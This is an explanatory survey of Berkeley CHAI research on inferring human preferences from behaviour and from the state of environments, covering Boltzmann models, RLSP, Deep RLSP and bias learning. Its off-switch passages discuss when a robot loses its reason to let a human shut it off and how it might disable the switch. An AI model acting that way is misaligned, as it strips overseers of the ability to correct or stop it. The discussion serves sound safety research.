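# Inferring human preferences from implicit information: research at the Center for Human-Compatible AI

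## Up to 2018: inferring what people want from what they do

Preference inference is the problem of working out what a person wants from evidence about what they do. Suppose Alice sends a household robot to a door across the room and forgets to mention a vase in the way. She has been walking around the room for some time, and a careless person would probably have broken the vase by now. It is still intact, so she has presumably been taking care. Her shoes are in a neat row by the front door, so she must have arranged them. Alice did neither thing for the robot's benefit, but the robot could still learn from both that she likes her vase intact and her hallway tidy.

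The vase comes from Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, and the shoes from Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*. Both papers belong to a line of research at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a group based at the University of California, Berkeley. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the standard AI textbook, founded it in 2016. Conn (2016) reported in *New Center for Human-Compatible AI* that most of the money came from a $5,555,550 grant by the Open Philanthropy Project. CHAI (2022) says it aims to turn AI research towards "provably beneficial systems", which people can still control when the systems match or exceed human decision-making.

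CHAI's research starts from a criticism of the usual way of building AI systems, in which engineers write down an objective for the system to pursue. Nobody can write down everything they want, so the written objective is always a stand-in for the real one. CHAI's alternative is a machine designed to satisfy a person's actual preferences, which starts out uncertain what those are and treats human behaviour as evidence about them. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) formalises this as a game. The human and the robot are both rewarded according to the human's preferences, but the robot does not know those preferences at the start, so playing well includes the human teaching and the robot learning. A machine with a fixed objective has no such reason to learn from a person who objects to what it is doing.

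Five researchers appear repeatedly in the work on implicit signals: Rohin Shah, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel, Smitha Milli and Hong Jun Jeon. As of 2026, Shah is at Google DeepMind and Milli is at Meta's FAIR laboratory, according to CHAI's *Our People*. Dragan directs AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, according to the profile *Anca Dragan*, and Abbeel leads Amazon's frontier model research, according to GeekWire.

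### Describing Alice and her room

To reason about Alice, a machine needs a precise description of the room and of what she might want in it. The researchers used a Markov decision process (MDP), a model from planning theory that describes acting over time. An MDP consists of states, actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, and a reward function, which scores states or courses of action by how much the person wants them.

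The room can be simplified to a grid. Alice starts on one square, the vase stands on the next, and the door is on the one after that. A state records where she is and whether the vase is whole. Her actions are steps to neighbouring squares, and a step onto the vase's square always breaks it. A trajectory is a sequence of states and actions over time. Two trajectories matter here. One goes straight through the vase in two steps, and the other goes around it in four.

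The reward function works through features, which are measurable properties of a state. This example has two: whether Alice is still short of the door, and the number of broken vases. Each feature has a weight, and the reward of a state is the weighted sum, which Shah and colleagues write as $r(s) = \theta^T f(s)$, with $f(s)$ for the features and $\theta$ for the weights. Say that every moment short of the door costs Alice 0.5. If she also minds broken vases, every moment with a broken vase costs her another 1. Adding up along each route, with the walk ending at the door, gives these totals:

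| What Alice wants | Straight through the vase | Around it |
|---|---|---|
| She does not mind broken vases | −1 | −2 |
| She minds broken vases | −3 | −2 |

Each row of this table shows ordinary planning, which finds the best route for a given reward function. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts with an MDP whose reward function is missing, plus one or more observed trajectories, and looks for a reward function that would account for them. If Alice walks around the vase, the bottom row accounts for her walk better than the top row does. But any penalty above 0.5 per moment for a broken vase would send a perfect planner around it, so the detour alone can't show whether she would mind a broken vase a little or a lot.

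### From a choice to a belief about the reward

People also take wrong turns, and a machine that ignored this would read a preference into every stumble. It therefore needs a human model, meaning an assumption about how a person's behaviour depends on the reward function. The usual one is Boltzmann rationality, on which a person picks an option with probability proportional to the exponential of its reward times a number β:

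$$P(c \mid r) = \frac{\exp(\beta \, r(c))}{\sum_{c'} \exp(\beta \, r(c'))}$$

Here $c$ is the chosen option, $r(c)$ is its reward, and the sum runs over everything the person could have chosen. The rationality parameter β measures how reliably the modelled person picks better options. With two options worth 1 and 0, she picks the better one with probability 0.5 at β = 0 (a coin toss), 0.73 at β = 1 and 0.993 at β = 5. Only the difference between the rewards counts, so the same figures hold for options worth −2 and −3. When the difference is tiny, the modelled person chooses nearly at random. When it is large, she almost never errs. (Multiply all the rewards by ten and divide β by ten, and nothing changes, so a value of β means something only relative to the scale of the rewards.)

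Psychologists and economists use the same formula, and Jeon and colleagues offer a justification for it. If the only assumption is that a person's choices fall short of the best available reward by some fixed amount on average, the Boltzmann formula is the maximum-entropy distribution, which adds as little further assumption as possible. A larger average shortfall means a lower β. This makes the formula a sensible default for a machine that has no other information about how Alice errs, but it isn't evidence that people's mistakes follow this pattern.

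Bayes' rule then turns a model of choices into a method for learning rewards. The machine starts with a prior probability for each candidate reward function, multiplies it by the probability that a person with that reward function would have made the observed choice, and rescales so that the results sum to 1:

$$P(r \mid c) \propto P(c \mid r)\, P(r)$$

We can return to the table with β = 1 and a machine that starts with even odds on whether Alice minds broken vases. Alice walks around the vase. She would do that with probability 0.73 if she minds and 0.27 if she doesn't, so the machine's belief that she minds rises from 0.5 to 0.73. A second detour raises it to 0.88. With β = 5, a single detour raises it from 0.5 to 0.993, and with β = 0, the machine learns nothing however many detours she makes.

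So β determines how much the robot infers from each action, and a wrong value makes those inferences unreliable. Suppose Alice is distracted and walks into the vase. A robot that assumes β = 5 would assign a 99.3% probability to her not caring about vases.

### Signals people send and signals they leak

Most methods for inferring preferences by 2018 used signals that people give on purpose. In a demonstration, a person performs the task for the robot to learn from. In a comparison, she sees two trajectories and picks the one she prefers. Ratings, spoken instructions and reward functions that engineers write down are also deliberate.

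Leaked signals are the evidence people leave about what they want while doing something else, such as pushing a robot arm out of the way, hitting a robot's off button in a panic, or living in a house for a year. Someone who hits the off button wants the robot to stop now. Jeon and colleagues argue that the robot should also infer that whatever it was about to do probably had a terrible reward, and should avoid the same disaster next time.

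The main argument for using such traces is that they can reveal preferences people forget to state. An instruction has to cover the task and the much larger set of things the robot should leave alone. Shah and colleagues explain that Alice forgot to mention the vase because her home already satisfied that preference, so nothing prompted her to think of it. Deliberate signals are weakest for preferences like this, whereas the intact vase provides evidence without any effort from her. The drawback is that leaked signals are harder to interpret. When a person compares two options, the robot knows what both are, but when she shoves the robot, it has to guess what else she might have done, and a wrong guess leads it to infer the wrong reward.

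### Three earlier results

The later work on leaked signals drew on three earlier results, one about human error and two about unusual kinds of evidence.

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, challenged the assumption that people err at random. A model that assumes random errors will infer that someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit wants to smoke. The three researchers, at Oxford and Stanford, therefore built simulated agents that err systematically. Some have false beliefs, such as that a closed noodle shop is open. Others discount the future hyperbolically, so that a reward at delay $d$ shrinks by a factor of $1/(1+kd)$, where a larger $k$ means steeper discounting. Such an agent takes $100 now over $110 tomorrow, yet prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. A "naive" agent doesn't foresee that its preferences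 will change, so it sets out for a vegetarian café, passes a donut shop and gives in. A "sophisticated" agent foresees the temptation and takes a longer route to avoid the donut shop. The program infers an agent's preferences, beliefs, discounting and noise together from its observed route.

In one test the agent ate at the donut shop twice and at the café once, taking the long road on the café trip. A model without time inconsistency inferred that the agent preferred donuts, and could explain the café trip only as noise. The full model assigned a probability of 0.59 to the agent preferring the café. Of 50 human subjects who saw the same three trips, 54% (plus or minus 7 points) also said the café. This is weak support for the full model, because an even split lies within the margin and human opinion was the only standard of comparison. Evans and colleagues called for a better one. The result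 does show that a machine can infer opposite preferences from the same behaviour, depending on which errors its model of humans allows.

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) applied the Boltzmann formula to the reward function that an engineer writes. It treats the written reward function as evidence about what its designer wants, meaningful only in the setting she had in mind. In the paper's example, Alice programs a robot for a landscape of grass and dirt, and the robot later meets lava, which she never considered. The model assumes that she is more likely to write a reward function the better the behaviour it produces, by her true preferences, in the landscape she was thinking of. Because that landscape has no lava, a reward function that punishes lava and one that ignores it produce the same behaviour there, so her choice of one is no evidence against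 the other. The robot ends up uncertain about lava but fairly sure about grass. In a workable approximation, the robot runs IRL as if it had watched β demonstrations of the behaviour that the written reward produces in the original landscape.

The researchers then had the robot plan for the worst case among the reward functions that were still plausible. On simulated maps with 5% lava, this robot entered lava less often than one that followed the written reward literally, even when its sensors had no category for lava. It did worse when a classifier trained only on the familiar terrains first labeled each square, because the classifier could label lava as the target. A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar would also avoid good things, such as an unexpected pot of gold. The tests used simulated designers, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left studies with real people, whose mistakes might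 be systematic, for later.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines whether a robot has reason to let a human switch it off. The robot can carry out a plan at once, switch itself off, or announce the plan and wait for the human to allow it or press the switch. Suppose the robot assigns a probability of three quarters to the plan being worth 1 to the human and one quarter to its being worth −1. Acting at once is worth 0.5 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the human always chooses correctly, waiting is worth 0.75, because she blocks the plan whenever it would do harm. The paper proves more generally that, with a rational human, a robot that is uncertain whether its plan is good or bad always does better by letting her control the switch. This advantage disappears if the robot is certain.

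The robot's reason to wait can also disappear when the human makes mistakes. If the human in the same example is Boltzmann-rational, waiting is worth 0.74 at β = 5 but only 0.48 at β = 1. Going straight ahead is worth 0.5, so in the second case the robot does better by bypassing her. (The paper's β runs the other way, with 0 meaning perfect rationality.) Bypassing the human is sometimes desirable, since a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch. But the robot's willingness to accept correction then depends on how sensible it thinks people are. Making the robot more uncertain than the evidence warrants would restore its reason to wait and also make it less useful.

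*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) argued that the Boltzmann assumption is typically unrealistic, and worked out the robot's best move for any pattern of human irrationality. To use this result, the robot needs a correct account of human error, and the analysis does not show how to get one. The robot cannot simply infer it from behaviour, because a mathematical proof shows that behaviour alone cannot separate reward from bias. How far a machine can rely on a simple human model was one of two large questions still open in 2018.

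The other question was which further signals reveal preferences. Written reward functions and button presses had both proved usable as evidence, at least in toy settings. In the off-switch game, the button press is the robot's only source of information. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues pointed out that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needs elsewhere and then decide for itself whether to stop. One obvious source was the room as Alice had left it, which a robot can inspect before it has seen anyone act.

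## 2019 to 2021: reading preferences from the state of an environment

Shah and colleagues built a method on the general idea that Alice's intact vase illustrates. People arrange much of their surroundings to suit themselves, so the current state of a place is evidence of what they want, even for a robot that has never watched them. That evidence can also point to tasks, as when apples in a basket next to an apple tree suggest that somebody wants apples picked.

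The main alternative at the time was to penalise the robot for changing things. Relative reachability, which Krakovna and colleagues proposed in 2018, compares the robot's action with doing nothing and penalises the robot for every state that has become harder to reach. The penalty for breaking a vase is large because the robot can no longer reach any state with a whole vase. The method also heavily penalises using up a battery to keep a toy train running, even if Alice would be glad of it. Shah and colleagues argue that doing nothing looks like a safe default only because people have already put the room in order, which makes a careless action more likely to spoil it than improve it. A robot that could infer their preferences from the room could avoid the side effects they dislike and still cause the ones they want.

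### Adding up the possible pasts

Ordinary IRL needs a trajectory, but the robot has only the last state of one. Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP) therefore considers every trajectory that Alice could have followed to reach that state. Alice began in state $s_{-T}$, and the robot finds the room in state $s_0$, $T$ steps later. The robot knows how actions change the room and which features might matter, but not their weights $\theta$.

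RLSP assumes that Alice is Boltzmann-rational at every step:

$$\pi_t(a \mid s, \theta) \propto \exp(Q_t(s, a; \theta))$$

Here $Q_t(s,a;\theta)$ is roughly the total reward she can expect from then on if she takes action $a$ in state $s$. (There is no separate β, because the scale of $\theta$ does the same job.) The probability of a whole trajectory is the probability of its starting state, times the probability of each action Alice takes, times the probability that each action leads to the next state. Adding up the trajectories that end in the observed room gives the probability of finding the room that way:

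$$p(s_0 \mid \theta) = \sum_{\tau \text{ ending in } s_0} p(\tau \mid \theta)$$

Suppose Alice has four paths across the room that are equally good apart from the vase, and three of them would break it. If she is indifferent to breakage, she takes each path with probability 0.25, so the vase survives with probability 0.25. If breaking the vase lowers her reward by 3, then at β = 1 each destructive path has a weight of $e^{-3} \approx 0.05$ against 1 for the safe one, and the vase survives with probability 0.87. A robot that starts with even odds and finds the vase intact should assign a probability of 0.87 / (0.87 + 0.25) = 0.78 that she minds breakage. If it knows that she has made two such trips, choosing afresh each time, the probability rises to 0.92. An intact vase is evidence of her preferences only if she could easily have broken it. If the vase stands in a corner that no path passes,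 it survives whatever she wants, and the robot's belief stays at 0.5.

With many features there are too many candidate reward functions to compare one by one, so RLSP starts from a guess at the weights and improves it step by step. It needs the gradient, meaning the direction in which changing the weights makes the observed state more probable. Differentiating the logarithm of the sum above gives

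$$\nabla_\theta \ln p(s_0 \mid \theta) = \sum_{\tau} p(\tau \mid s_0, \theta)\, \nabla_\theta \ln p(\tau \mid \theta)$$

The last factor is the gradient that IRL would use if the robot had watched Alice follow trajectory $\tau$. RLSP averages these gradients, weighting each by the probability of its trajectory given the state of the room and the current guess about the reward. When each action has only one possible outcome, the IRL gradient is the features along the trajectory minus the features expected from the modelled Alice starting in the same state.

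In the four-path example, suppose the first guess is that Alice gives broken vases a weight of 0. No vase is broken in any past that fits the observed room, but an indifferent Alice would break 0.75 vases on average. The gradient is 0 − 0.75, so the weight goes down. At a weight of −3 the gradient is still −0.13, and it never reaches zero, because a harsher penalty always makes an intact vase slightly more likely. A prior that favours weights near zero keeps the weight from falling indefinitely. Shah and colleagues used a Gaussian prior, and with a standard deviation of 1 the weight in this example would settle at about −0.62.

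### Tests in small gridworlds

The researchers tested RLSP in simulated grid rooms. In each, they gave the robot an instruction that might leave out something Alice cared about. The robot then maximised the sum of the inferred reward and the instructed reward, weighted by a factor λ. The inferred reward alone tends to be highest in the current state, so a robot that followed only that reward would often do nothing. They compared RLSP with a robot that followed the instruction literally, one penalised for any change in the room's features, and one that used relative reachability.

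| Test | Literal instruction | Penalty for any change | Relative reachability | RLSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase on the way to the door | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Moving toy train | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Apple picking | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Batteries, instruction mentions the train | Succeeds | Only with a small penalty | Only with a small penalty | Succeeds |
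| Batteries, instruction omits the train | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Vase far from Alice's route | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

The toy train moves around a track by itself. The robot penalized for any change immediately broke the train to stop its position from changing. RLSP gave the train's position no weight, because no preference about it would help explain the state of the room.

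In the apple test, the robot had no instructions. It found two apples in a basket that had been empty at the start, inferred that Alice wanted apples there, and picked more. Neither penalty could lead to this, since a penalty can only discourage actions.

In the battery test, one of the two batteries was gone and the train was running. RLSP inferred that Alice wanted the train to run and that she disliked batteries, because the two preferences explain the state of the room almost equally well. The robot acted correctly even though its reward function was partly wrong. In a room without a train, the same function would reward it for getting rid of batteries.

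The far-away vase is the corner vase from the worked example. The researchers first gave RLSP Alice's true starting point, the bottom left corner. No sensible route from there to her goal went near the vase, so RLSP gave broken vases a weight near zero, and the robot walked through the vase on its way to a different door. When the researchers instead gave RLSP a uniform prior over her starting point, the robot avoided the vase, because from some starting points her shortest route would have gone through it. This success is a bit odd, since Alice never took those routes. In the ordinary vase room, the uniform prior made the penalty on broken vases smaller, but it also removed a spurious preference for carpets, which RLSP had inferred because the few routes from the known start mostly crossed a carpet.

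RLSP must also assume how long Alice has been acting. If the assumed $T$ is too short, the robot learns little, because someone who has taken one or two actions could have been pursuing almost any goal. If it is too long, the robot still learns what to avoid, since a vase that has stayed intact for longer is even stronger evidence of care. But it gets worse at inferring tasks, because collecting only two apples in 100 steps implies little interest in apples. In the gridworlds, a robot with the wrong $T$ did at worst about as well as one that had only the instruction. Shah and colleagues warn that this may not hold outside gridworlds, since people make long plans and a robot may see the room halfway through one.

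A more basic requirement is that the robot knows how the room works. If it did not know that trains move by themselves, it could not separate what Alice did from what would have happened anyway. Even with that knowledge, RLSP misses preferences that are satisfied without human effort. People want oxygen in the atmosphere, but they did not put it there, so RLSP cannot infer this preference from the oxygen's presence. The researchers consider this a minor problem for household robots and a potentially important one for more capable systems.

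### Deep RLSP: running time backwards

RLSP computes its sum by going through every state of the environment, which is feasible for a small grid but not for a body with continuously moving joints. *Learning What to Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) replaced the full sum with a sample of possible pasts. Its method, Deep RLSP, works backwards from the observed state. One neural network predicts which action Alice has just taken, and another predicts the state she took it from. Alternating between the two produces a plausible history.

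Deep RLSP then goes to the start of that history and simulates forwards, using a person who has the currently guessed reward function. The gradient is approximately the difference between the two sets of features:

$$\nabla_\theta \ln p(s_0 \mid \theta) \approx \mathbb{E}_{\text{backward}}\Big[\sum_t \phi(s_t)\Big] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{forward}}\Big[\sum_t \phi(s_t)\Big]$$

Here $\phi(s_t)$ stands for the features of state $s_t$. Suppose the current guess is that Alice enjoys breaking vases, and the observed vase is intact. The backward simulations contain an intact vase because they have to end in the observed state. The forward simulations can end in other states, so in them Alice breaks the vase. The update therefore raises the reward for intact vases. The updates stop once the two kinds of simulation match.

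Deep RLSP learns its features with a separate network, so they don't have to be written by hand. This network learns by compressing and reconstructing states from recorded movement, usually random. The reward is still a weighted sum of the features, because a network that learned features and reward together from a single state could reward only that exact state. Deep RLSP still needs a simulator to run the environment forward in time. When Lindner and colleagues tried to learn the forward model too, the resulting behaviour did not transfer to the actual environment.

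They tested Deep RLSP on simulated bodies in the MuJoCo physics simulator. For each task they trained an expert on the true reward and gave Deep RLSP a single state from the expert's behaviour, including the speeds of the joints. They compared it with AverageFeatures, which ignores the past and rewards the robot for keeping its features similar to those of the observed state. They also ran GAIL, an established imitation method, which received the expert's action and the next state as well. The scores are averages over three runs:

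| Task | Deep RLSP | AverageFeatures | GAIL | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance a pendulum | 303 | 6 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Cheetah runs forward | 4,591 | 6,466 | −288 | 13,236 |
| Cheetah runs backward | 5,730 | 12,443 | −335 | 13,361 |

Simulating the past made performance worse at running. A snapshot of a running cheetah shows a body moving fast in one direction, and rewarding similar states is enough to make the cheetah run. Deep RLSP beat AverageFeatures on the pendulum, but its score has a standard error of 299, which over three runs means that one run earned nearly all of the reward. The pendulum also falls so quickly under random movement that the researchers had to supplement the training data with recordings of an expert balancing it.

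The case for simulating the past is better in the gridworlds, where Deep RLSP, using the original hand-written features, matched RLSP's behaviour. AverageFeatures concluded from the remaining battery that the robot should not use batteries up, which is the mistake one would expect from a method that ignores how the room got that way. (It also broke the vase, though mostly because the feature counted broken vases and so stood at zero. Counting whole vases would probably have fixed that.)

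Deep RLSP's most striking result was learning to balance the cheetah on its front leg, a skill with no obvious reward function. From a single state of the cheetah balancing, it learned a policy that balanced and moved slowly forward, although the cheetah sometimes dropped back to its feet or fell over. AverageFeatures produced nothing similar. Jumping was harder to learn. Deep RLSP produced erratic hops from one state and needed 50 states to match the original jumping fairly closely, presumably because the cheetah could have reached a mid-air position in many ways. Lindner and colleagues judged these skills by watching videos, after a numerical comparison proved uninformative.

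They simulated at most ten steps into the past, since errors in the backward models build up quickly. They also found that optimising the learned reward functions harder produced worse behaviour, and the balancing cheetah tended to fall or flip. Deep RLSP had learned to imitate the skill better than it had learned a reward function for it, which is a problem if the aim is to find out what someone wants.

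In all these tests, the states came from trained programs or hand-built scenes, not real homes. A real room may be messy because its owner is too busy to clean it, so its state can be a poor guide to how clean the owner would like it to be. People may also share a room, but both versions of RLSP assume one person, so they would treat a compromise between housemates as a single person's preference. Lindner and colleagues think shared rooms will probably need new algorithms.

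### When the room and the instruction disagree

People usually give a robot an instruction because they want something to change, but the reward inferred from their room favours leaving it alone. Both RLSP papers added the inferred reward to the instructed one in their gridworlds, so the outcome depended on the weight given to each. Lindner and colleagues raised the weight on the inferred reward until the robot's behaviour changed. This worked because they had deliberately chosen instructions that led to bad behaviour, but a robot in someone's home would not know whether its instruction was bad.

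Shah and colleagues suggested separating the task Alice was doing, which the robot should not copy, from the background conditions she respected while doing it. They also suggested that the robot could ask her about a conflict. Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, looked for a way to handle the conflict before she answers. In their example, Alice says she wants avocado toast but nearly always eats cake. She may have mentioned toast to impress her friends, or she may want to eat healthily but give in to temptation. Either way, at least one model of Alice assigns high probability to the wrong preferences. Multiplying the two pieces of evidence, as Bayes' rule recommends, then works badly, because every candidate reward function is very improbable given one source or the other. The researchers wanted the robot to become less certain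 when the sources conflict.

Their method, Multitask Inverse Reward Design (MIRD), combines two reward functions by mixing the behaviour they produce instead of averaging their weights. It draws a random fraction $b$, then simulates a batch of trajectories, with roughly a share $b$ from an agent pursuing one reward function and the rest from an agent pursuing the other. It then runs IRL on the batch as if one person had produced all of it, to get a single combined reward function. Repeating this with new values of $b$ gives a range of combined reward functions. Krasheninnikov and colleagues proved that a robot following any of these would, on average, earn at least as much true reward as one following the worse of the two originals. This guarantee is modest, since both originals may be bad.

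The researchers tested MIRD in a simulated kitchen with a planner that avoids destroying options. Flour can become dough or pasta, dough can become cake or toast, and none of these steps is reversible. If one reward function favours cake and the other toast, the robot should make dough and then wait. MIRD was among the methods least likely to let the toast reward overwhelm a weaker cake reward, although it occasionally left the robot doing nothing.

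Suppose that both reward functions also mildly favour pasta. If each is wrong about its favourite food, pasta is the best choice, but making dough rules it out. MIRD made the dough, while a variant called MIRD-IF, which allows each feature's weight to come from either source, kept the flour. MIRD-IF protects against more kinds of error, but the robot gets less done. In the test that used a reward function inferred by RLSP, the kitchen already contained a cake and the instruction also favoured cake, so the two sources agreed. The test showed that the methods could act on that agreement, but not how they would handle an instruction that conflicted with the state of the kitchen.

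### Later work on scenes and arrangements

In *Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past*, Chandra, Chen and colleagues (2023) also simulated the past, but without assuming its length. They describe RLSP as highly sensitive to $T$, a stronger criticism than its inventors made. Their method infers a person's goal from one snapshot, which may show the person only partway to it. It traces paths of any length backwards from the snapshot, much as graphics software traces light from the camera back to a lamp. On a small grid it needed about 10 samples per goal, where an earlier method had needed over 300,000. Its inferences correlated strongly with the judgements of 200 human participants. This is good evidence about how people interpret a scene, but observers can misjudge what somebody wants.

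Newer systems for tidying rooms mostly rely on a language model's general knowledge instead of simulation. For *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context*, Ramachandruni and Chernova (2025) had 72 people each arrange groceries, toiletries and other household items on pictured shelves six times. Their system, ContextSortLM, uses GPT-4 to infer a person's preferences from five of their arrangements, allowing for objects with more than one acceptable place. It then places new items on a shelf that may already be partly full. It matched the person's own placement for 59% of items. ConSOR, an older method that has no language model and uses only the current shelf as input, matched 37% in familiar types of room and 31% in new ones.

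This is closer to real homes than a gridworld is, because the preferences belong to real people. But the participants were arranging objects on request, so their shelves resemble demonstrations more than traces left by accident. ContextSortLM also doesn't model how an object came to be where it is. The researchers report that a misplaced object, such as a coffee mug in the fridge, can distort the preferences it infers. RLSP models Alice as Boltzmann-rational, which means she sometimes makes mistakes, so it can treat the misplaced mug as one of them.

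Two other recent projects test whether models can infer unstated preferences. In *Inferring the Unspoken* (2025), a model receives several examples of a person's past behaviour and a description of the current scene, then chooses from a list of possible preferences. This makes the task closer to ordinary IRL than to RLSP. In *CUE-Mem* (2026), the evidence for an implicit preference appears only in the background of an image or in ambient sound. A language model generates the preferences and the clues, so the right answer is known, but no one has shaped the scene by living in it.

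Software agents face a version of the vase problem too. A user who asks an agent to delete old documents to free up space does not expect it to delete active projects or files without a backup. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tests agents on 205 such scenarios, in which the agent could discover the unstated requirement by inspecting its simulated surroundings. The best of 16 models, GPT-5.2-pro, met every requirement in 48.3% of them. That figure understates how often such models succeed in ordinary use, because the researchers discarded every scenario that all the leading models passed. Unlike RLSP, the test does not require an agent to work out what a particular user did in the past. Most people would share the requirements, so an agent can pass by using common sense and inspecting its surroundings carefully.

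*Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) lists relative reachability as a forerunner of current work on language-model agents. It notes that researchers have mostly studied these agents' side effects by testing finished systems, and it instead tries to improve the agents through training. None of the trained versions learned to ask the user on new tasks where the intended contact was ambiguous.

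## From 2019: learning human biases, and the cost of modelling them wrongly

RLSP treats Alice's errors as random noise, although Evans and colleagues had shown that a robot that does this can mistake a systematic error for a preference. The robot would do better if it could learn from Alice's behaviour both what she wants and how she errs.

### Why behaviour alone is not enough

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that this is impossible without further assumptions. They describe a person as a reward function plus a planner, a possibly biased procedure that turns the reward function into behaviour. Any behaviour is compatible with any reward function, because the planner could ignore the reward function and always produce that behaviour. Alice's detour around the vase could therefore mean that she wants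 to keep it whole, wants it smashed, or doesn't care. Watching her for longer doesn't help, because the result holds even if the robot knows what she would do in every state.

A robot cannot rule out such planners as contrived just by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the explanation, and by this measure some empty explanations are among the simplest. In one of them, Alice wants nothing and her planner is just a list of what she does. Simplicity also barely separates an explanation in which Alice maximises a reward function $r$ from one in which she minimises $-r$, because both predict the same behaviour and the two minus signs add almost nothing to the program. A robot that settled on $-r$ as her reward function would bring about whatever she most dislikes.

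The two researchers also conjecture that any explanation people would accept is longer than the empty ones, because it has to specify how strong each bias is and when it operates. The sign problem doesn't depend on this conjecture. They conclude that a robot needs "normative assumptions" about what people want or how they err, which no amount of observation can supply. People seem to share some of these assumptions, since they often agree about when someone else is being irrational.

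### Learning the planner from data

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019), Shah, Gundotra and colleagues looked for a small set of assumptions that would make the problem solvable. In their example, a student starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline. A robot that assumes human errors are random can't tell whether the student underestimated the work or wanted to finish late. Programming in the tendency to underestimate would fix this case, but nobody has a complete list of human biases.

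The researchers instead represented the planner with a value iteration network. Value iteration is a standard planning method that gives every square a value and repeatedly updates it from the values of neighbouring squares, so a good square gradually raises the values of squares farther away. The network performs ten rounds of similar updates, but learns from data how each update works. Training can hold the rewards fixed and change the network until it reproduces the person's actions, or hold the network fixed and change the rewards.

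Shah and colleagues assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. That assumption does not rule out a person who consistently minimises $-r$, so each of their two algorithms adds another. Algorithm 1 assumes that the robot knows the rewards in some tasks. It learns how the person plans from those tasks, then uses this to infer the rewards in the others. Algorithm 2 assumes that the person is close to optimal. It first trains a network to imitate a simulated optimal agent, then adjusts the network and the rewards together to fit the person's behaviour.

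The tests used twelve simulated demonstrators. Six were noise-free: an optimal agent, the naive and sophisticated discounters that Evans and colleagues had modelled, a short-sighted agent, and two that over- or underestimated how reliably their moves would work. The other six were Boltzmann-noisy versions of these. Each algorithm received 8,000 demonstrations on random 14×14 grids with seven rewarding or penalising squares. Algorithm 1 knew the rewards for 7,000 of them. The researchers then planned optimally with the inferred rewards and recorded what share of the maximum true reward this earned:

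| Method | Average of all twelve | Optimal demonstrator | Boltzmann-noisy demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, assuming optimality | 67.0% | 87.3% | 8.5% |
| Network, assuming Boltzmann rationality | 79.7% | 73.9% | 90.7% |
| Algorithm 1 | 89.5% | 86.9% | 91.4% |
| Algorithm 2 | 86.4% | 88.5% | 91.3% |
| Algorithm 2 without the near-optimal start | 2.6% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Exact planner, no learning of biases | 71.9% | 98.1% | 8.7% |

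Learning the planner beat both fixed assumptions on average. Algorithm 2 needed the near-optimal start, as the sign problem would suggest. Without it, the algorithm learned almost nothing about what the demonstrator wanted, even though it predicted an optimal demonstrator's moves on new grids 72.4% of the time, compared with 63.6% with the near-optimal start.

Shah and colleagues nonetheless concluded that the benefit of learning is "dwarfed" by the loss from replacing an exact planner with an approximate network. Their evidence is the last row of the table, where the exact planner reaches 98.1% on optimal demonstrators. They report 86.2% for Algorithm 2 in the main text, but the appendix lists that figure under a variant that trains the planner and rewards alternately, and gives 88.5% for the joint training that Algorithm 2 uses. The network therefore lowers the score by roughly 10 or 11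 points here, which is comparable to Algorithm 1's gains of about 10 points over the Boltzmann assumption and 22 over the optimal one.

The exact planner also does well only when its assumption about the person roughly holds. On Boltzmann-noisy demonstrators it falls to 8.7%, and its average is 17.6 points below Algorithm 1's. In the experiment, an exact planner beat a learned one when its human model was right but lost when that model was badly wrong. Every demonstrator was simulated, so it is unclear which case applies to real people.

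### What a biased person reveals

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, asked how much a robot could learn from a biased person if it knew the bias exactly. They started from the Bellman update, the rule that value iteration applies at each round:

$$V(s) \leftarrow \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\big[r(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\big]$$

The value of state $s$ is the best that any action $a$ offers, counting the immediate reward and the value of the next state $s'$. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later rewards. Chan and colleagues modelled each bias as a change to one part of this rule. A short-sighted person has a lower $\gamma$, an optimist inflates the probabilities $P$ of good outcomes, a loss-averse person exaggerates negative rewards, and a Boltzmann-rational person replaces the strict maximum with a softer one.

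Chan and colleagues found, contrary to their expectations, that perfect rationality was often not the most informative about a person's reward. Suppose Alice chooses between two options. If she is perfectly rational, she takes the better one every time, whether it is better by 0.1 or by 2. If she is a Boltzmann chooser with β = 1, she takes it 52% of the time when it is better by 0.1 and 88% when it is better by 2, so a robot that watches enough choices can work out how strongly she prefers it. Chan and colleagues proved that, in problems like this, perfect choices can reveal nothing about the reward while Boltzmann choices reveal it completely. The proof assumes that the robot knows β and the exact choice probabilities, but the robot could only estimate those probabilities from many repeated choices.

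The same thing happened in 20 small random MDPs. Over 30 steps, every bias except loss aversion had at least one setting that made inference better than with a perfect planner. Other settings, especially extreme ones, made it worse.

In a driving simulation, a car had to merge into a lane with two other cars. The robot knew how many steps ahead the driver planned, and had to infer which of four weights the driver gave to keeping up speed. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way under all four weights, but one who planned only three or five steps ahead and strongly preferred speed drove off the road to overtake.

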